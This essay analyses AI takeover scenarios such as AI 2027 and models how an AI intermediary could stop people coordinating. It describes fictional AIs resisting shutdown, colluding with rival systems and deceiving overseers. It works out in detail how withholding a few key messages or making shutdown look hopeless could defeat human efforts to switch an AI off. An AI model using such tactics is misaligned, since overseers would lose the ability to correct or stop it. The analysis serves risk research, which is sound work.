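Writing out a takeover scenario in detail helps expose gaps in it. An author who has to decide what the committee knows in October and which people can still shut the AI down in December will notice if one event contradicts another. The detail also shows dependencies that are hard to see in the general argument. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee that demands stronger proof than anyone can supply, a competitor two months behind, and a monitoring system that the AI under suspicion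 helped to design.

Comparing scenarios can test how much such details matter. The later scenario, which has rival American companies and an Agent-4 that fights its shutdown, ends with people alive and still governing Earth. But it also has slightly easier alignment, a somewhat more competent government and a larger role for AI manipulation, so we can't tell which of these changes led to humanity's survival.

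None of this establishes how likely a takeover is. *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy but admits that "much of this is guesswork". It compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best people to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Its writers scrapped the story and started again many times before they had one they found plausible. They would have kept going until they got one, so the plausibility of the final story is weak evidence.

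Some plot decisions have even less to do with probability. The rival-AI scenario's main author thought the final agreement could plausibly collapse and lead to a world war, but he had it hold largely because that branch was easier to model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI built a third of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around a fictional AI named Sable. The book's website says they chose the setup "because it's plausible and easy to write".

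Yudkowsky and Soares also warn in their *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction and that each choice in it may seem plausible in isolation. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has an 11% chance. Takeover could still be likely, because many different plots could end in it. Christiano thought listeners could remove almost any single part of his account and some risk would remain. He put the probability of the outcomes he described at "tens of percent", but this was his overall judgement, not a figure derived from the story.

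Critics have complained that this debate relies too heavily on fiction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and a made-up AI where readers would expect evidence. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Both complaints are fair if someone uses a scenario to prove that takeover will happen, but they matter less if the purpose is to help a government identify which of its procedures would fail first.

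### Whether silence, meetings or rival AI systems would prevent it

An official who normally gets three safety reports a day and suddenly gets none would surely ask why. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could simply cut people off for more than a few hours. An AI might use some other emergency to hide the silence, which would fit MIRI's expectation that it would distract people with visible events. But an emergency also makes people pay attention and look for other ways to reach one another.

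The objection is much weaker against misinformation, because the AI doesn't create a conspicuous silence in either scenario. Reports keep coming, the critics keep talking, and Agent-5 only makes sure that nothing decisive turns up. The President's decision in the rival-AI scenario is the more promising defence. He doesn't wait for an explanation of every ambiguous result, so an AI that can only produce ambiguity can't stop him. His rule would sometimes shut down a harmless AI, and a competitor might not follow it.

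Officials also meet in person, where no assistant can rewrite what they say. They could compare the advice they have received and notice that the AI had given a general and a senator conflicting advice. But they may all have read the same misleading briefing, and talking privately wouldn't show them whether the test results they are discussing are genuine. For that they would need something they could check without the AI, such as equipment they can inspect themselves.

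OpenBrain's researchers do get their meeting, but they lose the committee vote 6–4. A few more honest conversations might well have changed one member's vote and produced a tie, and the authors don't claim otherwise.

The remaining objection is that different AI systems might not cooperate. Christiano accepts that a single misbehaving AI would usually be manageable, because others would oppose it or alert people. He worries that the most capable systems could share a flaw from similar training, and that each would then join a takeover if it expected the others to join. He compares this to a revolt or a coup. Each system has a reason to behave as long as it expects people to stay in control, but if a war or some other shock changes that expectation, they could all turn against people at about the same time.

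In the scenarios, having a separate AI system helps but isn't always enough. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is caught because the older model reports it, but people then fail to act on the report. The American and Chinese systems later find a bargain that both prefer to fighting, despite their different goals. In the rival-AI scenario, Elara-3 tells the White House about the bargain it was offered, while the hostile systems keep their host governments uninformed. An honest AI gets people a better result there, but it can't recover everything they lost.

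As with the warehouse workers, blocking communication between the AI systems might keep them from acting together. In the rival-AI scenario, OpenBrain tries this by locking the memory that Agent-4's copies share, but the stolen copy is already working with DeepCent's model.

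## Mathematical models of altered messages and blocked coordination

The takeover scenarios do not specify how many messages an AI would have to alter before a group decided differently. Mathematical models can estimate this number if we accept their simplified assumptions about how people respond to one another. Models of opinion track how people's beliefs change as they hear each other's views, while models of coordination treat people's wishes as fixed and predict whether they will manage to act together. In these models, an AI needs to alter far fewer messages to stop a group from acting than to change what the group believes.

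### How opinions settle without AI

The most widely used starting point is the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It represents an opinion as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, a person updates her opinion to a weighted average of the opinion she started with and the opinions she hears from others. The weight on her starting opinion is her stubbornness, *s*. If she started at 0.2, hears an average of 0.6 and has a stubbornness of 0.3, she moves to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. In every later round, she still gives 30% of the weight to 0.2, not to the opinion she held in the previous round.

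*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates a standard result about this model. If everyone is at least slightly stubborn and can influence everyone else, directly or through others, each person's opinion settles at a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions. Discussion alone therefore can't move anyone outside the group's starting range, so if all the members start below 0.5, they will all stay below it.

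Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the model partly because other researchers had tested it on people, including members of book clubs and negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Those tests support the model's rule for how people influence one another, but none of them involved AI.

### What changes when AI edits every message

Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI that transforms each opinion on its way from one person to another. In the version they analyse mathematically, someone with opinion *x* appears to others to have the opinion

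f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here *v* is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and *m* is how much of the original opinion survives the edit. If *m* were 1, the AI would change nothing. The lower *m* is, the closer every message moves to *v*. The update rule for person *i* becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

where wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*. The only difference from the standard model is that people respond to f(xⱼ) instead of xⱼ.

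With a stubbornness of 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, each person gives a weight of 0.30 to her own starting opinion, 0.56 to what other people really think, and 0.14 to *v*. This is why Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network. If she follows 100 people equally, each of them gets a weight of 0.0056, so the AI counts for as much as 25 of them. Its opinion is also fixed, and she can't unfollow it because she doesn't know it is there.

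To measure how far such a neighbour moves the whole group, Tsirtsis and colleagues start with the one-off bias, which is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. It equals (1 − m) times the distance from the average starting opinion to *v*. They then prove (as Proposition 3.3) that once opinions have settled, the group's average has shifted by

one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

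compared with the same discussion without AI. The proof requires everyone to be equally stubborn and to have as much influence on others, in total, as others have on her. Friends who influence each other equally meet the second condition, but a celebrity with a million followers doesn't. The network multiplies the bias whenever m(1 − s) is greater than *s*, because what people pass on to each other then outweighs what holds them to their starting opinions.

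Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.45, slightly against some proposal, and *v* is 0.70. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The factor is 0.7 / 0.44, or 1.59, so the average rises by 0.08 and settles at 0.53. Most of the rise comes in the first two rounds. The average is 0.485 after one round and 0.505 after two, when the group as a whole leans in favour.

Whether a vote would change depends on how opinions are distributed. Suppose 100 people all listen to one another equally and vote in secret according to their real opinions. Both groups below start with 60 opponents and 40 supporters, and an average opinion of 0.45.

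| Group | Starting opinions | After discussion without AI | After discussion with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60 people at 0.40, 40 at 0.525 | 0.44 and 0.47: all 100 against | 0.51 and 0.55: all 100 in favour |
| Divided | 60 people at 0.25, 40 at 0.75 | 0.39 and 0.54: 60 against, 40 in favour | 0.47 and 0.62: 60 against, 40 in favour |

The AI shifts both groups' averages by the same amount, but it reverses the majority in the moderate group and changes no votes in the divided one. This model therefore gives more reason to worry about questions where most people are lukewarm than about those where they have firmly taken sides.

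A very light edit isn't enough even in the moderate group. With *m* = 0.98, the one-off bias is only 0.005. The network more than doubles it, but the average still ends at 0.46.

### What the simulations add

The formula assumes a simple network and an AI that edits everything. Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations on a real section of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They used Gemma 3 12B's edits to real posts to estimate how it transforms opinions on each topic. In the simulations, the AI edited every post by a randomly chosen share of users and left everyone else's posts alone.

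In the main setting, 40% of users leaned in favour, with opinions around 0.75, and the rest had opinions around 0.25. Average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion on abortion stayed on the "against" side for all 100 rounds, but it became more favourable as the share of AI users grew. Topics with more biased edits generally showed larger shifts in opinion across the network.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then gave the AI to 60% of users and varied the stubbornness and the initial balance of opinion. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion started out almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

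The figure of 8.9 is the highest in a range of settings, so it is not a forecast. In the simpler model, where everyone is equally stubborn and gives their own starting opinion a weight of s, the factor is always below (1 − s)/s, so it could reach 8.9 only if s were about 0.10 or less. The ratio can also be high because the edits barely change the average at first, which makes a modest later shift many times larger by comparison.

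### How much depends on the assumptions

The network and the AI's edits came from real data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the users' opinions and stubbornness themselves. Stubbornness matters a great deal, as the worked example shows when we change nothing else:

| Stubbornness | Factor applied to the one-off bias | Final average (from 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
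| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

When stubbornness is above about 0.44, the network weakens the bias and the average stays below the midpoint. People are presumably more stubborn about abortion than about a new parking scheme, so no single row describes a society on every issue.

People also differ in how stubborn they are. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) finds that these differences strongly affect how quickly opinions settle, where each person ends up and what the group thinks overall. Suppose that in the divided group the 60 opponents have a stubbornness of 0.5 and the 40 supporters have none. The average stubbornness is still 0.3, but the stubborn majority can withstand this AI quite well. The average opinion now falls to 0.25 without AI and reaches only 0.39 with it, because the supporters have no stubbornness to hold them to their initial opinions.

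The assumption of a constant bias is harder to defend. Companies replace their AI models every few months, and a feature can disappear, as LinkedIn's did. The mathematical model also assumes that readers don't correct for the edits. If they knew *m* and *v*, they could undo them. A post that appears to express 0.50 must have started at (0.50 − 0.14) / 0.8 = 0.45. Real readers don't know these numbers or which posts the AI edited, but they could still correct for part of the bias if they suspected that online posts in general had become slightly too enthusiastic.

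Assuming that people adopt AI at random could make the simulated effect too large or too small. The same number of users will spread the bias further if the most-followed accounts use AI more than others, and less far if the heaviest users have few readers.

A single number also can't describe everything that matters about an opinion. A warehouse worker can strongly favour a strike and be certain that it will fail. An edit could make her message sound less certain without changing how much she appears to want the strike.

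The model also keeps the network fixed, but people choose whom to listen to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* points out that a conversation may look friendlier because those who felt unheard have left it. In the simple model, rearranging the network wouldn't affect the average as long as everyone remained equally influential. Rearranging it could matter a lot on a platform where a few accounts have most of the audience.

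The model assumes that people's starting opinions never change, however long they live with the AI, which may understate the effect over decades. If each new generation instead started from the average at which the last one settled, the average in the worked example would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, 0.58, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.66. It would keep approaching 0.70, and stubbornness would only slow it down. This is close to the gradual argument, though it requires the same bias to last for generations.

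### One person who doesn't hear

The opinion model does not include a decision to act, but *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) does. In its models, people choose whether to act, and the risk depends on how many others act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before she does. Granovetter's main illustration is a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky.

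In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds for joining a riot of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees her and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody is willing to be second, and only one person riots.

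An AI intermediary could have the same effect without changing anyone's threshold. Suppose the 100 people are at home and learn from their phones who has joined. If the person with threshold 1 is never notified about the first mover, she stays home. The person with threshold 2 has then heard of only one participant, so he stays home too. The same happens with everyone else, so one missing notification reduces the turnout from 100 to one.

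Granovetter observed that a newspaper would probably describe his first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker, though the crowds were almost identical. The same mistake would help conceal an AI's interference. Investigators of the failed protest would see 99 people who chose to stay at home, and might reasonably conclude they didn't want to protest.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but outcomes can also be sensitive to small changes under other distributions. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people ended up rioting when the standard deviation was below roughly 12.2, but nearly 100 did once it passed that value. Near that point, a small change in which messages people receive could decide the outcome.

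But such fragile protests often fail without any interference, so an AI that wanted to prevent one might only have to wait. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which each threshold from 0% to 99% was equally common. There is a 37% chance that the crowd contains no instigator, and a 14% chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So at most one person riots in about half of these crowds. He also ran simulations in which friends had more influence than strangers, and for most of the settings he tried, the most common result was a single rioter.

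### Messages that might not arrive

In the threshold model, people react to what they have seen others do. When everyone has to move at the same time, as in a surprise strike, each person must predict what the others will do. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a tiny chance of losing a message can prevent perfectly rational people from coordinating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* tells the story with two players, Lizzi and Joanna. Each can play safe or take a risk. The risk pays off only if conditions are favourable and both women take it, and we can assume that the loss from taking it alone is larger than the gain from succeeding together. Conditions are unfavourable with probability 0.51, and only Lizzi finds out whether they are favourable. If they are, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, and each computer then confirms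 every message it receives until one gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

1. Joanna receives nothing. Either conditions are unfavourable (probability 0.51) or they are favourable and the first email got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). It is about 99% likely that they are unfavourable, so she plays safe.
2. Lizzi's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Either the email got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely that Joanna received nothing and will play safe, so Lizzi plays safe.
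3. Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply. By the same reasoning, it is slightly more likely that her confirmation got lost. Lizzi would then be in the position described in step 2 and would play safe, so Joanna does too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. At a loss rate of 1%, the computers exchange 100 messages on average when conditions are favourable. Both women then know that conditions are favourable, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of steps, but neither takes the risk because they still lack common knowledge.

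Real people would almost certainly go ahead after two or three confirmations, and Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, so it doesn't show that an AI could paralyse a society by losing one email in a hundred. The useful part is step 2, where someone who gets no reply can't tell whether her message or the answer went missing. If acting alone is dangerous enough, that doubt may stop her. An AI that occasionally dropped confirmations could create this doubt even if it delivered every original message.

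*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when the sequence of messages is more realistic. It also holds for more than two players who meet publicly, as long as they never all meet together. This is roughly the position of the warehouse workers, who talked within their own groups but never all gathered.

In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a trustworthy mediator informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages rarely get lost. With a 1% loss rate, a player who hears from the mediator can be 99% sure that the other has heard too, and she no longer has to wonder whose confirmation went missing. An AI could be a very good mediator, but it could also easily stop the people who relied on it from coordinating by informing only one side.

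### Making the opponent look too strong

Propaganda can prevent people from acting together even when no messages are blocked. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. The citizens don't know exactly how many are needed, and the regime can spread propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is. If each piece of information the citizens receive is precise enough, the propaganda makes the regime harder to overthrow, even though they know it might be misleading them.

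A simplified example with a fixed rule for the citizens suggests why precise information can help the regime. Suppose that the regime falls if more than 45% of citizens rise up. Each citizen reads an estimate of this percentage and rises up if it is below 50, but the regime adds 6 points to every reading. If readings are precise to within 1 point, everyone reads a figure between 50 and 52, and nobody rises up. If readings vary by up to 20 points in either direction, they are spread evenly between 31 and 71. About 47.5% of citizens then read a figure below 50, and the regime falls. A small lie can discourage everyone when readings are nearly the same, because nobody gets an encouraging figure by chance.

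In Edmond's full model, citizens choose their own rule and take the propaganda into account. They can't subtract it the way readers could subtract a known editing bias, because they don't know how much the regime has exaggerated. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (2008), an earlier draft, explains that the regime exploits differences in what citizens believe. A citizen who sees through the propaganda still has to worry about those who don't.

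Edmond finds that a regime becomes easier to overthrow when citizens have more sources of information and its costs of manipulation rise accordingly, unless controlling information has strong economies of scale. AI could create such economies. A government that wants to slant ten newspapers needs ten compliant editors, but a single model that already summarises the news, answers questions and drafts emails could slant all of these at little extra cost. A person who compared several sources might then be comparing outputs of the same system.

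*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) treats revolutions, bank runs and speculation against a currency as the same kind of problem, in which a defender manipulates information so that its opponents fail to coordinate. A misaligned AI would be such a defender if people were jointly deciding whether to shut it down and it could influence what they knew about its abilities. It could make shutdown look hopeless or unnecessary. Edmond's model applies more directly to the first case, because the citizens in it already want the regime gone.

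### Why blocking takes fewer messages

In a group of 100 people, the AI in the opinion example has to edit everyone's post in two successive rounds, 200 posts in total, before the average passes the midpoint. If the AI stopped editing after opinions had settled at 0.53, the average would fall back below 0.5 within two rounds. In Granovetter's crowd, which is the same size, the AI has to withhold only one message. If the chance to act passes before anyone finds out, the AI never has to interfere again.

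An AI can block coordination by interfering with fewer messages than it would need to shift the average of 100 posts. Each altered post moves the average only slightly, and the other 99 partly offset it, whereas coordination that depends on a chain of messages fails if one link fails. The AI also doesn't need to persuade anyone, because people who are already afraid of acting alone will stay at home if they hear nothing.

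To block coordination by hiding a single message, the AI has to know which message matters. In the warehouse strike, each group needed to expect 130 participants. If the AI had hidden only the drivers' promise, the day and night shifts would each still have expected 140 people, and the strike would have gone ahead. If it had hidden only the day shift's promise, the night shift and the drivers would have expected 120, and the 80 day workers would have walked out alone. Similarly, if the AI cut off a random person from Granovetter's crowd other than the instigator, 50 people would still join on average. A directional bias doesn't require knowing which message matters, so it is more likely to cause harm by accident.

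In most real groups, more people are also ready to join at each stage than are needed to keep a protest growing. Suppose that two people have each threshold from 0 to 49. Two people act without encouragement, which is enough to bring in the four people with thresholds 1 and 2. To stop the protest there, the AI must keep the news from all four, since one more participant would set off the rest. If it waits until ten people have joined, it must keep the news from twelve. The AI therefore has the fewest people to block at the beginning, when it is also hardest to tell whether anything is about to happen.

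Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's threshold model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to small disturbances. Suppose the AI has hidden the first mover from the person with threshold 1, but each of the 99 people at home has a 1% chance of joining on impulse. The chance that at least one of them joins is 63%. If the person with threshold 1 hears about it, or is the one who joined, everyone else follows. To prevent this, the AI would have to keep intercepting messages for as long as people remained willing to act.

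People whose attempt to coordinate is blocked may also try again. An AI with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt has only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row, if the attempts are independent. Workers who fail to strike on Monday can usually try again the following week, but officials who have a few hours to shut down a dangerous system may get only one attempt.

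## What coup plotters and authoritarian governments gained from controlling communication

Coup plotters also tend to get only one attempt, and they have long started by seizing a radio or television station. Authoritarian governments have years rather than hours, and they use that time to filter what citizens tell one another. Researchers can study the records that both have left, but they cannot yet do this for a misaligned AI.

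### Why plotters want the radio station

About half of all coup attempts fail. To find out why, the political scientist Naunihal Singh collected data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 for *Seizing Power* (2014) and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He counted an attempt as successful if it removed the government for at least a week and a substantively different one took over (Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

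Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said they had joined the side that looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. They told him their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh rejects the common views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. Each side wants to rule the country, so each has a reason to avoid a civil war, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

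Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing, so each person's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition.

Suppose an officer prefers the government. Backing the government is worth 10 to him if it wins, backing the plotters is worth 6 if they win, and backing the loser is worth 0. If he thinks the plotters have a 50% chance of winning, loyalty is worth 5 on average and joining them is worth 3, so he stays loyal. If a broadcast raises his estimate to 70%, loyalty is worth 3 and joining is worth 4.2, so he joins the plotters even though he still prefers the government.

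According to Sutton (2016), a review also titled *Seizing Power*, Singh says plotters should use their airtime to announce that they have already won and that almost the whole army has joined them, rather than to explain why they are right. He calls this "making a fact", because the announcement may come true if enough officers believe it. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh adds that a general should read the statement himself, since viewers will assume he wouldn't show his face unless he expected to succeed. He also says that broadcasting creates common knowledge, whereas Twitter spreads information privately.

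A 1966 coup in Ghana, earlier than the Ghanaian cases Singh studied, shows how few soldiers it can take to seize a radio station. The plotters sent 124, and only eight got through, according to Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup*, which tells the story from the side of the deposed president, Kwame Nkrumah. At 6 a.m. Colonel Kotoka announced on air that the army and police had taken over and that "the myth surrounding Nkrumah has been broken", as Dowse records in *Military Police Rule*. Fighting was still going on at the president's residence. The coup succeeded, though it might have done so without the broadcast.

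### Moscow, August 1991

Singh's only detailed case outside Ghana is the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, in which hardline officials tried to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They failed within three days even though the top of the military supported them, which is hard to explain if force determines whether a coup succeeds.

The plotters cut off Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home on the Black Sea (Euronews, *30 years since the failed August coup*, 2021). *Televorot* (Bonnell and Freidin, 1993) describes how the plotters dealt with the media. At one in the morning on 19 August 1991, the head of state television telephoned a senior manager of the TASS news agency and summoned him to party headquarters. At dawn, paratroopers surrounded the television centre. The plotters let only nine newspapers continue to publish.

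That morning, television showed *Swan Lake*, and presenters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. Before Gorbachev's reforms, Soviet television had often switched to classical music and ballet after a dramatic event, such as the death of a leading official, so the ballet gave viewers a fairly good hint that something had happened.

The plotters began to lose control of the news coverage on the same day. State television broadcast their press conference live, and a young reporter named Tatiana Malkina asked whether they understood that they had carried out a coup. That evening the news programme *Vremya* read out the plotters' decrees. Then, with soldiers in the studios, it showed footage of people building barricades and of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Vremya* normally had about 150 million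 viewers. Sergei Medvedev, who made the report, lost his job because of it but was reinstated two days later.

On 20 August, a mid-afternoon bulletin reported Yeltsin's decrees against the coup, the condemnations from abroad and the protests in several cities. Few people usually watched at that hour, but according to The Moscow Times (2018), the whole country seemed to tune in after the information blackout.

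Yeltsin's side won partly by misleading people too. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters were much stronger, but Yeltsin's supporters convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

It is hard to tell how much television contributed to this. Bonnell and Freidin cite accounts of military and KGB officers who refused to carry out orders against Yeltsin. If those officers would have refused regardless of the television coverage, the broadcasts only spread the news that the coup was failing.

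### How strong the evidence on coups is

Singh's statistics support his theory less directly than his interviews do. As Sutton points out, the statistics rest on two patterns: coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and the outcomes of past coups help predict those of later ones. Senior officers may succeed more often because they are more believable when they claim to have won, or because they command more soldiers.

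Orbach objects that the data begin in 1950 and leave out the European, Chinese and Japanese coups of the decades before. He uses the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows. Early that afternoon, the conspirators told officers that the entire army had joined them, and this claim influenced many officers while nobody knew whether Hitler was alive. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and after Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on air that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters deserted. They kept claiming that everyone was with them, but few officers believed them with Hitler alive.

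Controlling the broadcaster is not always enough. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz names several failures, including Turkey in 2016. She also notes that plotters in Ghana in 1967 confused senior officers about who was in charge, until mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. A coup might also fail because the government is popular, even if bad messaging appears to be the cause.

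In his handbook *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) now says that plotters gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a dozen stations and people increasingly get their news from social media. An AI intermediary that summarised most of those sources could restore some of the advantage of controlling a single channel.

### What Chinese censors remove

A government already in power can choose which messages to suppress. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested whether China's censors remove criticism of the state or remove posts that could help people act together, whatever opinion those posts express.

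Their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, then checked each post repeatedly to see whether it had disappeared. The main collection contained about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and the researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283.

Chinese censors mainly removed posts connected with protests and other events that might bring people together, including posts that supported the government. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to be removed than others. According to Lantern's summary of the results, when posts about an event with the potential for collective action suddenly surged, the share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by one point during surges about a policy and by four during surges about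 other news. For example, after the police arrested Ai Weiwei in April 2011, posts about him and deletions of those posts both rose sharply, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, because posts about protests might differ from other posts in ways they hadn't measured. Their assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, which the researchers assigned to accounts at random, according to UC San Diego's summary of the project. The team also set up its own social media site and dealt with Chinese firms as a customer to learn how censorship worked from the inside. King's *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* reports that in both studies, sites routinely published criticism but were much more likely to censor posts that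 could lead to collective action.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined this conclusion in light of public consultations, in which the government invites comments on its policies. If much of the surviving criticism appeared during these consultations, it would be weak evidence that the government tolerates criticism it hasn't asked for.

These studies measure what censors removed, not how many protests they prevented. They are good evidence that a government with great resources considers coordination more dangerous than criticism. That view fits the threshold models, in which blocking a few messages can keep people who already agree from acting together, but the government could be wrong about what keeps it in power.

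### Distraction, friction and protest in Russia

In 2017, King, Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these posts praise China or the Communist Party's revolutionary history, and they avoid arguing with critics. They seem intended to change the subject.

Roberts calls this flooding in her book *Censored* (2018). She distinguishes it from fear, which relies on punishment, and friction, which makes information slower or harder to get. Most people won't bother to get round a blocked website, though a determined reader will find a way. An AI intermediary that moves a message to the bottom of an inbox also creates friction.

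Evidence from Russia comes closer to measuring what control over communication is worth. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, Russia's largest social network, made protests more likely in December 2011, after a disputed parliamentary election. Comparing cities by their number of VK users would be misleading, since people in cities with many users might have been readier to protest anyway. The study instead uses the fact that VK, by an accident of its early history, spread faster in the home cities of students who had attended university with its founder.

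A 10% increase in VK use raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use also increased support for the government, so the network probably helped people coordinate rather than turning them against the authorities. Cities whose users were more divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. However, the study measures the effect of having a channel. An AI that quietly altered some of the messages in a channel might achieve much less than a government that removed the channel.

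### A company head who never needs a coup

People might use AI to control communication in a similar way. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is set at OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, but assumes that AI systems do what their developers intend. The CEO has the company's AI secretly trained to be loyal to him, which is misuse rather than misalignment because the AI does what he wants.

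Once the AI is in general use, it advises nearly everyone with ambitions, writes their speeches and tells them what to post. It does this better for the company head and his allies, and occasionally sabotages his rivals at decisive moments. It also runs most social media algorithms, or writes their code, and uses them to promote flattering stories about him and demote critical ones. When members of the committee that oversees the AI consider taking more power themselves, it talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The heads of rival companies suspect him, but officials attribute their suspicion to envy.

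He never needs to seize a television station. He replaces the president's advisers with people loyal to him, and the AI times the news of his growing influence to cause as little outcry as possible. The public jokes about his dominance at first and later accepts it as fact.

In this scenario, however, he is in "an essentially winning position" once he secures the AI's loyalty, well before the public campaign begins, so control of communication isn't what wins him power. He secures that loyalty by getting a few compliant employees to give him access, under the pretext of an investigation into spies. The project's team members put the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI doesn't take over by itself. Those are guesses about every way it could happen, so they don't show how much steering would contribute.

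The scenario draws heavily on research by Forethought, whose report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises the concern that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups required. AI Futures Project adds that an AI that serves the person planning such a takeover would look basically identical, from the outside, to one that exploits that person before turning on them.

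### How far the comparison with a misaligned AI holds

Plotters and censors knew which messages they wanted to stop. Their history is therefore a reasonable comparison for a misaligned AI with a goal, but it is of little use for understanding a directional bias that nobody intended and that affects calls to strike and holiday greetings alike.

A blackout is also easy to notice. In Moscow, it drew people to the first bulletin that told them what was happening. Chinese websites often leave a notice where a censored post used to be, which helped King and colleagues distinguish censorship from a technical fault. A reworded email carries no such notice, so we can't assume people would react to it as they do to a blackout. But researchers could build on the 2014 experiment to look for a consistent bias, by sending messages they had written themselves through many accounts and comparing what they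 sent with what arrived.

The need for staff limited the plotters and censors more than it would limit an AI. In 1991, the plotters depended on editors who could broadcast reports the plotters didn't want and on officers who could ignore orders. Chinese sites each employed up to 1,000 censors. King (2014), in slides for a talk titled *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, put the total at about 200,000 people, who worked largely by hand. Software that blocked keywords was too easy to fool. People mocked the official policy of a harmonious society by writing the Chinese for "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese for "harmonious". A language model can often recognise such wordplay from the context, so a censor using one would need far fewer people.

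If each of 20 editors independently has a 5% chance of refusing to lie, the chance that at least one refuses is 64%. If 20 copies of one AI replace them and always behave alike, that chance is only 5%. Uniformity is also a risk for the AI, because people who catch one copy lying have a reason to distrust the other 19. A misaligned AI also needs people to keep its computers running, unless it can do without them.

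The comparison is weakest on physical force. Officers listened to a plotter's broadcast because choosing the wrong side could get them killed. Chinese website operators obey the government because it can fine them or shut them down. An AI that handles email can't punish people who ignore it, so it would have to get those who control physical force to act for it or to do nothing. Getting them to do nothing seems easier, because an officer who might join a general he expects to win has little reason to join an email assistant. The AI could avoid this problem by working through a person, as in the company-head scenario.

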